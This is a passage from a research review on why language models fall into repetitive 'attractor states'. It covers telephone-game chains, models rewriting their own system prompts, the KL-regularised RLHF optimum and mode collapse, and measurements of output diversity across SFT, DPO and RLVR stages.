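The cycles withstood a fair amount of disturbance. Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after each round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, although swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. Neither switching at random between four prompts nor rotating between four models broke the cycle, so it doesn't depend on one model's peculiarities. But all the open models were post-trained, so it could still be a common effect of post-training.

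The selection rule, which kept the most probable of the model's ten candidates in each round, probably made the cycles stronger. This is close to greedy decoding, which must eventually end in a cycle. Keeping a random candidate instead weakened the pattern.

Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) compared greedy decoding with sampling in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*. Under greedy decoding, chains typically fell into a fixed sentence or a short cycle within a few steps. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". For sampling, they ran GPT-4o-mini for 500 rounds on 450 opening sentences. In the last 50 rounds, between 66% and 76% of the chains, depending on the source of the opening sentences, were still producing sentences new to that chain, while 5–11% had narrowed to three sentences or fewer.

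These results conflict less than they seem to, because Geng and colleagues counted a sentence as new if it differed by a single character, while Wang and colleagues measured similarity. A chain can keep producing new sentences that are similar to old ones. In most of the sampled chains, about ten sentences accounted for an estimated 62–74% of the time.

Geng and colleagues also estimated transition matrices from the first half of each run, with each common sentence as its own state and all the others merged into one. The second eigenvalues were around 0.6 to 0.7, which would normally mean that a chain's starting point stops mattering within a few rounds. But the resulting stationary distributions predicted the second half of the runs less well than the frequencies from the first half did, and the researchers concluded that the chains hadn't settled after 500 rounds. Merging the rare sentences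 may explain the discrepancy, since it hides any slow drift among them. A researcher who sorted conversations into a handful of topics could likewise wrongly conclude that they had settled.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six chat models much more freedom than paraphrasing does by letting them rewrite their own system prompts. Each run started from an empty prompt. The model drafted a new version, tested it in conversations, and then either adopted it or declared itself finished. After each change, the next round started with the new prompt and a handover note. Each model had nine runs: three with no assigned goal, three with instructions to make itself happier, and three with instructions to improve itself. The usual limit was 20 versions.

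| Model | Runs in which it declared itself finished |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 |
| Grok 4 | 6 of 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 9 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut one prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 versions, and it didn't finish. Its prompts stayed around 200–300 words long, and roughly 30% of the distinct words changed each time. The judge had no reliable preference in any of 20 blind comparisons of answers written under successive GPT-4o prompts.

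Gemini 3 Pro returned to earlier personas in a loose cycle. In one run it called itself the Weaver in versions 10, 14 and 19, and a gardener or cultivator in versions 5, 11, 15 and 20. Each new persona began by criticizing the last. For example, the version after the Weaver called the Weaver's tapestry beautiful but dead, and took up gardening instead.

If a model can end the conversation, ending it is an absorbing state, which is a state with no way out. A conversation will eventually reach that state if the chance of ending at every turn stays above some fixed value greater than zero. Most self-play tests don't let models end the conversation, but when Anthropic did, Claude Opus 4 usually ended it before reaching the bliss state.

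Stroganov found that final prompts from the same model shared more of their value words than prompts from different models (an average overlap of 0.59 versus 0.48), and took this as evidence for attractor states. That seems premature, because every run started from the same empty prompt, and the values common to all the models (honesty, clarity and curiosity) were there from the first version. The models may have stayed near where they started. The study also can't separate the stages of training, because what it calls a base model is the finished chatbot with no system prompt.

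### The telephone game

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) varied the starting point in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They took 20 human-written texts, including news articles, scientific abstracts and social media comments, and passed each one through 50 steps. At each step, a model received only the latest text and an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. The researchers ran five chains for each text with each of six models, and measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

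They then fitted a straight line to the results:

final value = I + s × initial value

This has the same form as the toy model of spiritual intensity, with 50 steps treated as one, so the limit is I/(1 − s) if s is between −1 and 1. They called this limit the attractor's position and 1 − s its strength. For example, if I is 400 characters and s is 0.2, the position is 500 characters and the strength is 0.8.

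Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition. Attractors were strongest when the model had to continue the text and weakest when it had to rephrase it. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other properties and quickly fell to almost zero. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM as a Broken Telephone* that even a model told to preserve the meaning can lose information over repeated steps.

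"Strength" measures how little the original text matters after 50 steps, not how closely the endings agree. If the endings were scattered at random, s would be about 0 and the strength would be about 1, its maximum. This might explain why a higher temperature strengthened the attractors for rephrasing and taking inspiration, since randomness makes a chain depend less on its starting point, as it did in the tiny model of Zekri and colleagues. A straight line also allows only one attractor. With both Llama 3 models, positivity ended up with two peaks, and the calculated position could lie between them, where there may be few texts.

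Single replies also don't reliably predict where a chain will go. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B was less toxic than Llama 3 8B after one step, but Llama was much less toxic after nine. This complicates the idea that Claude's bliss state is a small bias that builds up, because the bias measured in single replies may not be enough to predict how a conversation ends.

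Of these experiments, only the telephone game compared base models with post-trained ones. Perez and colleagues ran both versions of Mixtral-8x7B and Llama 3 70B and found attractors in the base versions too. Post-training moved the attractors towards shorter and more difficult texts. It seemed to strengthen the attractor for toxicity and weaken the one for difficulty, but it didn't clearly move the attractors for toxicity or positivity.

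That last result counts slightly against preference training as the source of ever-warmer conversations. If preference training had made the models warmer and the loop had amplified that warmth, the post-trained versions should have settled on more positive texts than the base models. But the result comes from two pairs of models rewriting texts, and it doesn't separate preference training from SFT. The base models may also have continued the texts instead of rephrasing them as told, in which case some of the differences would come from the task rather than the training.

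## Why would preference training narrow what a model says?

In the telephone game, post-training didn't clearly make texts more positive. But the math of preference training gives reason to expect narrower replies to any one prompt, because the usual objective can make a model almost always give the kind of reply that only a modest majority of raters prefer. Whether this narrowing affects the thirtieth turn of a conversation depends on what the raters reward.

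### What the training aims for

RLHF raises the probability of high-scoring responses but penalises the model for drifting from a reference model, usually the version produced by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the trained model's responses, of the log of the ratio between each response's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference. The divergence is zero if the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the trained model favours responses that the reference rarely gives.

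The training objective is

average reward − β × KL divergence

where β is the price of drifting. If r(y) is the reward for response y, and π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference, the best possible trained model gives y the probability

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to one. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, calls this the "reward-tilted reference".

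To see why no other model does better, rearrange the formula to get r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. If we put that in place of the reward in the objective, the π_ref terms cancel, which leaves

β log Z − β × (KL divergence of the trained model from π*)

The first term is constant and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the trained model equals π*, which is also DPO's optimum.

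The optimum stays close to the reference when β is large, but as β shrinks, nearly all the probability moves to the responses with the highest reward.

### How 60% of raters become 98% of responses

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows what happens at this optimum when raters disagree. Suppose a user tells a chatbot they have finished an essay, and the reference model is equally likely to reply "Well done!" or "What's it about?" If 60% of raters prefer "Well done!", what should the trained model say?

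Reward models usually assume that the odds of a rater preferring one response to another are exp(reward gap). Odds of 60 to 40 therefore imply a reward gap of log(1.5), or about 0.405. The optimum divides that gap by β before taking the exponential, so the trained model's odds are

exp(0.405/β) = 1.5^(1/β)

At β = 0.1, the odds of the model saying "Well done!" are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so it says this 98.3% of the time. At β = 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1, so it says this 60% of the time, matching the raters.

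| Raters who prefer "Well done!" | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50.1% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 51% | 60% | 98.3% | Over 99.99% |
| 80% | 53% | 80% | 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% |

The penalty does little at β = 0.1 because it is smaller than the reward gained by abandoning one of two equally likely responses. Saying "Well done!" every time instead of half the time raises the average reward by about 0.2. The KL divergence for that change is log(2), or about 0.69, so the penalty is about 0.07.

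Slocum and colleagues report that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1. According to Lambert, an early RLHF system adjusted β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target, while many recent recipes for reasoning models and agents drop the KL penalty. A value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

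These percentages are for perfect training, which may never happen in practice. Lambert also cites evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model even without a penalty, because the model learns from its own samples. A model trained with β = 0 therefore won't necessarily end up with one response to each prompt.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that a trained model would choose one of two synonyms nearly all the time even if raters barely cared which it used, but this holds only if β is small enough. If raters split 51–49 and β = 0.1, the model chooses the preferred synonym 60% of the time. If raters are exactly tied, the formula leaves the reference model's odds unchanged.

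Some amplification may also be useful. In HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement may have been random error. If 60% of raters choose the correct answer and the rest misread the question, a model that gives the correct answer 98% of the time is better than one that gives it 60% of the time.

The researchers tested their explanation by changing the objective. A KL penalty does two jobs: it rewards entropy, a measure of how spread out the responses are, and it penalizes responses that the reference finds improbable. They gave the entropy part its own weight, α, which changes the optimum for two responses to

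π_ref(y)^(β/α) × p^(1/α), rescaled to add up to one

where p is the share of raters who prefer y. In the essay example, setting α = 1 brings the model back to 60% even if β is 0.1. When they fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct this way, a higher α generally made its responses more varied, though too high a value reduced their quality. This is fairly direct evidence that the entropy weight affects variety, at least in a 7-billion-parameter model.

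### Raters like familiar text

Majority amplification doesn't say which responses raters will prefer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters systematically favour typical text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have seen before and to trust what is easy to read. The researchers therefore model the reward as

r(y) = true quality + α log π_ref(y) + noise

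where α now measures the bias towards typical text, and a base model's probabilities stand in for typicality.

They estimated α from 6,874 pairs of responses in HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters still tended to rate the more typical response as more helpful, with α at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model was used to measure typicality.

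Putting this reward into the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(true quality/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

("∝" means that the probabilities still need rescaling.) If α is 0.57 and β is 0.1, γ is 6.7. Two equally good responses that started at 60% and 40% would end at about 94% and 6%. The formula therefore predicts that a model will narrow towards the responses that were already most likely under its base model, especially for jokes, stories and small talk, where many responses are about equally good. A better reward model won't help, because it will learn the bias more accurately. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that more ratings of the same kind won't help either.

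The size of the bias is less well established than its existence. The HelpSteer estimate uses the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. If α applies to the per-token average, its effect on a 100-token response is a hundred times smaller, and γ is about 1.06 instead of 6.7. Matching pairs on correctness also leaves other differences in quality. A more typical explanation may be clearer, in which case the raters were right to prefer it.

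Zhang and colleagues also found that a model can still produce much of the variety after preference training. When they asked a model for several responses with their probabilities, instead of just one response, its creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. The narrowing therefore depends partly on how the model is prompted.

### When several responses are equally good

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective would cause narrowing even with perfect data and unlimited computing power. Mode collapse is the field's name for a model settling on one or a few of many possible responses. They start from the same optimum and compare two responses:

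log odds after training = log odds under the reference + (reward gap)/β

If the reference gives the two responses equal probability and β is 0.001, a reward gap of only 0.1 makes the higher-reward response about 10^43 times as likely as the other. If the rewards are equal, the second term disappears, and a response that started out 15 times as likely as another stays 15 times as likely, whatever β is. In that case, training neither narrows the choice between them nor corrects the imbalance.

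When responses differ in both reward and starting probability, β determines which one ends up more likely. In one simulation, a familiar response earned a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one earned 1.0. The familiar response was still more likely at β = 0.15, but the rarer one became more likely when β was lowered to 0.10. Preference training can therefore move a model away from the base model's most likely response, which typicality bias alone wouldn't do.

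To test the theory on a language model, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random number, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up with a single answer, mostly 1, which the starting model favoured. This fits the broad claim about collapse but not the formula for equal rewards, under which the odds should have stayed the same. Something in the training process must have pushed the runs further towards one answer.

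Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a possible explanation. Standard reinforcement learning maximizes expected return, the average reward over whatever the model produces. Common outcomes therefore contribute more to each update than rare ones. Under idealized training, the log odds between outcomes i and j change at the rate

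p_i × a_i − p_j × a_j

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the model's current average reward.

Suppose a model gives answer A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. A and B each get a reward of 1, and C gets 0. The average reward is 0.8, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.2. A's update is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and B's is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so A's lead over B grows even though they are equally good. A is then more common at the next step, and its lead grows again.

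The formula produces no collapse when rewards are equal, though Sinha and colleagues describe collapse as inevitable. If A, B and C all earned 1, every advantage would be zero and nothing would change. The loop runs only while the model still gives a worse answer, and it slows as that answer becomes rarer.

Their clearest demonstration uses an agent moving around a grid, with no language model. Two destinations earned the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. The agent found both early, but eventually went almost exclusively to the one with more paths. When the researchers divided each reward by how often the agent reached that destination, the agent kept visiting both. By analogy, a kind of reply with many possible wordings, such as thanking someone, could have an early advantage over one with few.

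A forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, makes a related argument with the example of a model that can talk about either a wedding or a party. In the example, talking about weddings earns more reward, and the update keeps raising their score long after the model has learned to prefer them, until the model talks only about weddings.

### Where the explanations conflict

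These accounts conflict most clearly over equally good responses. In GX-Chen and colleagues' optimum, such responses keep their original odds, whereas typicality bias favours the more familiar one and the expected-return loop favours whichever is more common during training. The last two are hard to tell apart because familiar responses usually start out more common. Researchers could separate them by starting with a model that favours an unusual response and using an automatic check to reward that response and a typical one equally. Without raters, typicality bias could not affect the rewards, so any further drift towards the unusual response would have to come from the training process.

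Researchers also disagree about the KL penalty. Slocum and colleagues blame it for the loss of diversity, whereas Sinha and colleagues treat it as counteracting collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same optimum to prove that the penalty prevents mode collapse, but the proof shows only that no response's probability falls to zero. In the 80–20 example at β = 0.1, the less popular response still has a probability of about one in a million.

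Sinha and colleagues are right that raising β pulls the model back towards the reference model when the rewards are held fixed. Slocum and colleagues' stronger point is that β controls both how much the model learns from raters and how varied its responses are, so a developer who lowers it to increase learning also reduces variety.

For attractor states, the most important difference between these explanations is whether they require preferences. Majority amplification and typicality bias both depend on judgements of which response is better. The arguments about the objective and expected return apply just as well to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which the experiment with 1s and 2s used. If RLVR narrows models as much as RLHF does, the cause is more likely to be reward maximization in general than preferences.

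When GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a preference-style reward model, its responses also narrowed much less than the theory might suggest. The average number of distinct kinds of response went from 4.01 to 3.96 with one standard algorithm and 3.88 with another, both changes well within the margin of error. Responses became somewhat more similar in meaning, but their word sequences became more varied.

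### From one reply to a long conversation

Suppose every turn of a conversation is on topic A or topic B. At first, a turn on A has a 60% chance of being followed by another on A, and a turn on B has a 50% chance of being followed by another on B. In the long run, switches out of A must balance switches out of B, so A's share of turns is 0.50/(0.40 + 0.50), or about 56%.

Now suppose preference training raises the chance of staying on A from 60% to 98.3%, as in the essay example, and doesn't change the chances from B. A's share rises to 0.50/(0.017 + 0.50), or about 97%. After only five turns, a conversation that started on B has a 94% chance of being on A.

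But this result depends on training making A harder to leave than B. The same amount of narrowing can have quite different effects:

| What training favours | Chance of staying on A | Chance of staying on B | A's long-run share | Average stay on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting point) | 60% | 50% | 56% | 2.5 turns |
| Staying on A | 98.3% | 50% | 97% | 59 turns |
| Staying on either topic | 98.3% | 98.3% | 50% | 59 turns |
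| Leaving A | 1.7% | 50% | 34% | 1 turn |

Only the second row looks like an attractor state, where conversations arrive from elsewhere and then stay. In the third row, a conversation tends to stay wherever it began. In the last row, raters like a change of subject, and narrowing makes the model leave A almost every time it gets there.

It isn't clear which row describes real preference training. Raters usually judge one response or a short dialogue. Slocum and colleagues, for example, limited their training conversations to 512 tokens. A rater might prefer a reply that stays on topic because it answers the question, but that preference is weak evidence about whether two chatbots should still be discussing the same thing at turn 25. Few raters will have compared two replies to "Namaste" and a row of emoji, so the model's behaviour there depends on how it generalizes from very different conversations.

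The example also treats staying on a topic as if it were a single response. A topic allows many possible replies, and raters may choose between them for their accuracy, length or tone. Each reply also changes the next prompt, and Zhang and colleagues argue that different prompts collapse to different responses. A model could therefore give almost the same reply every time it receives a particular message and still move from subject to subject over a conversation.

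## How much diversity is lost, and at which training stage?

Post-training can remove more than half of the variety in a model's answers to a single prompt. Preference training accounts for some of that loss, but supervised fine-tuning (SFT) often accounts for more. Each stage's share depends on the training data and, in one family of models, on model size.

### "Are bugs real?"

The idea that RLHF makes models repetitive owes much to *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by the pseudonymous writer janus. Each time janus asked OpenAI's text-davinci-002, an early instruction-following version of GPT-3, "Are bugs real?", it replied in almost the same words that there is no one answer. It often gave the next token a probability above 99%. The older base model, davinci, gave very different replies from one attempt to the next. When janus asked for a random number between 0 and 100, text-davinci-002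 strongly favoured 97.

At a temperature of 1.4 the replies about bugs barely changed, and at 1.9 they became nonsense before other sensible answers appeared. This suggests that training did more than sharpen the model's probabilities, because a higher temperature should have undone sharpening alone.

janus also rewrote parts of the reply and let the model continue from there at temperature zero. After most edits, the text found its way back to nearly the same ending, that it is up to the individual to decide. One ending matched the original word for word, even though janus had just inserted a remark about people who naively mistake shadows for substance. Another edit did get the model out, and it concluded that bugs are probably real. janus called these endings attractors and found nothing like them in the base model. This is a real test of whether a text returns after a disturbance, but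 it covers a handful of edits to replies a few sentences long.

janus's post originally blamed RLHF. Within two weeks, janus learned that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on text-davinci-002, and it later emerged that the company had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023) then repeated the random-number test on text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, and found that it didn't fixate on 97 as text-davinci-002 had. Across four such prompts, the base model's answers weren't consistently more varied than the other models' answers. One reader replied that text-davinci-003 was clearly the narrower model for poetry, where it kept producing greeting-card verse.

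The correction doesn't fully clear preference training either. Choosing training samples by their ratings lets raters' preferences in through the data.

Kirk and colleagues compared SFT with RLHF more systematically in 2024. As *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports, RLHF made summaries more alike, both for the same text and across different texts. The similarity across texts is closer to an attractor state, because the starting points differ. But on instruction-following tasks, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity.

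### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

Some developers now publish a model's weights after every stage of training, so researchers can study the stages directly instead of guessing at OpenAI's methods. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied 13 checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3, all with 7 billion parameters. Three lines of training, called Think, Instruct and RL-Zero, start from the same base model. Think models write out their reasoning before answering, and Instruct models answer directly. Both go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RL-Zero models go through only RLVR.

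The researchers drew 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks, including summaries, code, maths, stories and questions about contested values. They stripped out the reasoning, embedded each final answer and averaged the distance between pairs. This distance is zero if all 16 answers have the same embedding and grows as their meanings spread out. On average, the following share of the base model's diversity was left after each stage:

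| Line of training | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | No SFT | No DPO | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of diversity came at SFT. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the training data, because about 2.3 million examples came from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. A model that learns to imitate two similar models will give a narrow range of answers, which leaves little diversity for DPO to remove.

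Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model, so diversity rose from 38% to 62% when Olmo was retrained on examples from more sources. DPO then cut it by 23 points to 39%, the largest average drop in the Instruct line, compared with a drop of only 4 points from DPO in Think.

Karouzos and colleagues think the difference arose mostly because Think's preferred and rejected responses were both already close to the model's usual output, so training on them with DPO would change it little. Instruct's answers were still more varied, which left DPO more diversity to remove. That's plausible, but Instruct's DPO dataset, unlike Think's, also included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model. No experiment swapped the datasets to test which difference mattered.

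Preference training may still have contributed to the large drop at SFT, because DeepSeek-R1's own training included preference rewards and Think may have copied some of the resulting narrowness.

The RL-Zero models kept a median of 94% of the base model's diversity, and never less than 71%, but they also improved much less. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they got between 50% and 61% right at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. They may have kept most of their diversity because they changed little.

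In the Instruct line, RLVR removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, presumably by favouring one reliable way of solving the problems. The loss also varies with the kind of reward. RL-Zero models rewarded for following checkable instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, while those rewarded for working code kept 88%.

### What kind of variety disappears?

Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers. If a base model gives eight correct answers and eight different wrong ones, training it to be right will make its answers more alike. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only correct answers. On HumanEval, a coding test, less than 10% of the drop in variety remained. On maths problems, 57–64% remained, and on a test of following format instructions, 83% remained.

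The loss of diversity was also large for stories, which have no wrong answers for training to remove. Sixteen stories from the base model had as much variety as about seven completely dissimilar ones, while sixteen from Think or Instruct had only as much as about 2.6. Yet an AI judge preferred the Think and Instruct stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so the training improved individual stories but made the set more formulaic.

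The wording of Think's stories became more varied over the same training. A score based on the number of different short phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone looking only at the phrase score would have concluded that post-training made the stories more diverse.

Writing out reasoning first might also have made the Think models' answers more alike. To test this, the researchers gave the models an empty reasoning section, so that they answered immediately. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 18%, but the answers were about as similar as before, except that stories became slightly more varied. The researchers concluded that the narrowing is in the weights, and that changes made only at inference time, when the model is running, can't fix it. The experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second, because it tested only one such change, and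 Zhang and colleagues got considerably more varied writing by asking a model for several responses with their probabilities.

### How many next words are plausible?

Comparing finished answers doesn't show where in an answer the narrowing happens. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured it token by token, using a quantity they call the branching factor. It is the effective number of plausible next tokens:

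branching factor = exp(average entropy per token)

where the entropy of one choice is −Σ p log p. If four tokens each have a probability of 25%, the entropy is log 4 and the branching factor is 4. If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the entropy is

0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.90

and exp(0.90) is about 2.5. There are three options, but they offer only as much choice as two and a half equally likely ones. If the token after that is certain, its entropy is zero, the average falls to 0.45, and the branching factor over both tokens is about 1.6.

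Yang and colleagues compared base versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 with their aligned versions, which had been through both SFT and preference training. The base models' branching factors were usually two to five times as high. At the start of a response the difference could be tenfold, with about 12 plausible tokens for a base model and 1.2 for its aligned counterpart. The lack of alternative tokens helps explain why sampling settings such as temperature have less effect on chatbots.

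The branching factor also tends to fall as a response gets longer, in base models as well as aligned ones. It fell even when the prompt was a string of random characters, which gave the model no topic to follow. To find out why, the researchers replaced the beginning of a text with random tokens of the same length and had the model continue from there. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model added its own words. Post-training lowered the branching factor throughout the response and made it fall faster early on.

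Unexpected news had a similar effect. The researchers gave models a task and a partly completed plan, then told them what had happened next. News that invalidated part of the plan left a larger number of plausible continuations than news of expected progress. The increase was smaller in heavily aligned models. If this carries over to conversation, outside information can make a narrowing exchange more varied, but post-training may weaken the effect.

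### Do assistant-style openings do the work?

Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training mostly teaches a model to begin responses with words that already lead to predictable text. After "Sure", for example, even a base model can predict fairly well what kind of response follows. To test this, they had the base version of Llama 3 70B write most of a response. Whenever it gave no next word a high probability, the much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct supplied one.

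Most of these interventions came early, and the base model's branching factor then dropped quickly. So a few assistant-style words can narrow a base model's output without changing its weights. The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because the smaller model supplied words where the base model was least certain. Inserting words in another style, predicted with equal confidence, would show how much of the drop comes from the assistant style itself.

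Again, no single training stage accounts for the loss of diversity. In stories by the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, SFT reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, SFT reduced it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. Yang and colleagues also tested an open set of models from another project, in which SFT cut the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm, cut it further to 2.17. A version of DPO that repeatedly collected preferences on the model's latest responses reduced it less.

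In both these results and the Olmo 3 results, preference training usually reduces a model's diversity further after SFT. The results don't support a general rule about which stage reduces it more.

### Similar answers from different companies

Models from different developers also resemble one another. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) collected 50 responses from each of more than 70 models to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot use. The study measured similarity between embeddings of the responses, on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, responses from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average was 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, beginning "Empower Your Journey".

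Those numbers are far above the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues report for randomly paired responses, a figure they offer as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. Random pairs usually answer different requests, so they share no topic or format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compared responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them scored above 0.8.

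That still leaves a smaller effect. In the original study, 61% of same-request pairs scored above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. This is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example, metaphors about time. They labelled responses from 43 of the original models and found that 90% used the river and only 3% used weaving, with the rest scattered over many rarer comparisons. Jiang and colleagues had described the metaphors as forming two visible clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Asking a newer set of models to write as a poet who avoids clichés made the embeddings more varied, but didn't significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

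Neither study shows that preference training causes the resemblance. Jiang and colleagues list shared pretraining data, alignment methods and contamination with other models' output as possible causes. People have also compared time to a river for thousands of years, so a model that imitates human writing accurately could favour that metaphor too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses for comparison, but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions.

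### Too varied as well as too uniform

Comparing a model with people can show that a drop in variety is an improvement, because the model may have been too varied before. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* makes this comparison by dividing how often two of a model's answers match by how often two people's answers match. A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means it's too varied. For example, if people split evenly between two answers, two randomly chosen people agree half the time. If a model gives one of those answers 90% of the time, two of its answers agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the ratio is 0.82/0.5 = 1.64.

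The researchers asked four small instruction-tuned models to answer survey questions as members of particular demographic groups. Three gave answers that were too uniform, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the fourth model's ratio started close to 1. On programming problems, two Gemma models wrote programs that were more alike than the ones people had submitted, but two Qwen models wrote programs that were less alike.

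Further SFT on human answers moved the models towards human levels of variety, whether they started above or below them. In the surveys, about 3,000 examples were enough to bring every median ratio within 10% of 1 and keep it there. Training on fewer examples could move a model further from human variety. The model that started close to human variety rose to a ratio of 2.2 on one survey before it recovered.

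SFT therefore doesn't necessarily reduce a model's diversity. Given enough data, it moves the model's diversity towards that of the examples. This fits both Think's collapse with two teachers and Instruct's partial recovery with more teachers. But the human-data experiments all started from instruction-tuned chatbots, so they don't show what SFT does to a base model.

### When a model can't be talked round

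A narrow default matters less if users can easily change it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether users can still do so after training that favours one side. They trained models on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflected opposing values, such as individualism and collectivism, and taught them to choose one side. They then asked new questions, including some on topics left out of the training, such as work and family.

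Under SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all the new questions. With more training, they also became worse at taking the other side when a prompt told them to. DPO and RLHF had the same two effects. The models' written answers followed the same pattern, although they stayed steerable for longer than the multiple-choice answers.

When a model failed to take the requested side, it usually also failed a separate test that only required identifying which answer matched that side, so the failures mostly weren't refusals. Dierking and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 a little extra training on such matching questions. Its success rate when told to take either side rose from near zero to over 90%, while its default position stayed largely the same.

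These experiments deliberately exaggerate normal post-training, which rarely pushes a single value in one direction. But they show that one-sided examples are enough to create a hard-to-shift default, even without comparisons between responses. They also show that a model's default answer and the difficulty of shifting it can change independently, so a survey of default answers will miss differences in that difficulty.

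### Many short answers, one long conversation

Nearly all of this evidence comes from asking the same question many times in separate conversations, so it doesn't show where a single long conversation ends up. The reader who complained about text-davinci-003's poems compared the problem to chess. A grandmaster facing a weak player may have many good moves at every turn, all of which lead to victory, so measuring the variety of moves wouldn't reveal how similar the endings are.

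Even a very predictable model can produce many different passages. With a constant branching factor of 1.2, a 100-token passage has 1.2^100, or about 80 million, effective continuations. These could be different stories or just different ways of reaching the same scene.

*Mysteries of mode collapse* includes an anecdote of that kind. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that the company had accidentally trained a GPT model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. Every story the model continued ended up at a wedding party. Usually the plot led there sensibly, but at least once the model ended the story, inserted a section break and began a new one about a wedding. Reaching the same ending from many different openings is much closer to an attractor state than giving a narrow set of answers to one question. But this is a second-hand account of a training accident, and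 the model was rewarded for positive sentiment rather than for responses people preferred.

The branching factor falls over the course of a single text, which shows that a model's choices tend to narrow as it generates more text. It doesn't show that different texts converge. Base models show the same decline, so preference training can't be the only reason long outputs become more predictable.

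## Do models repeat themselves without preference training?

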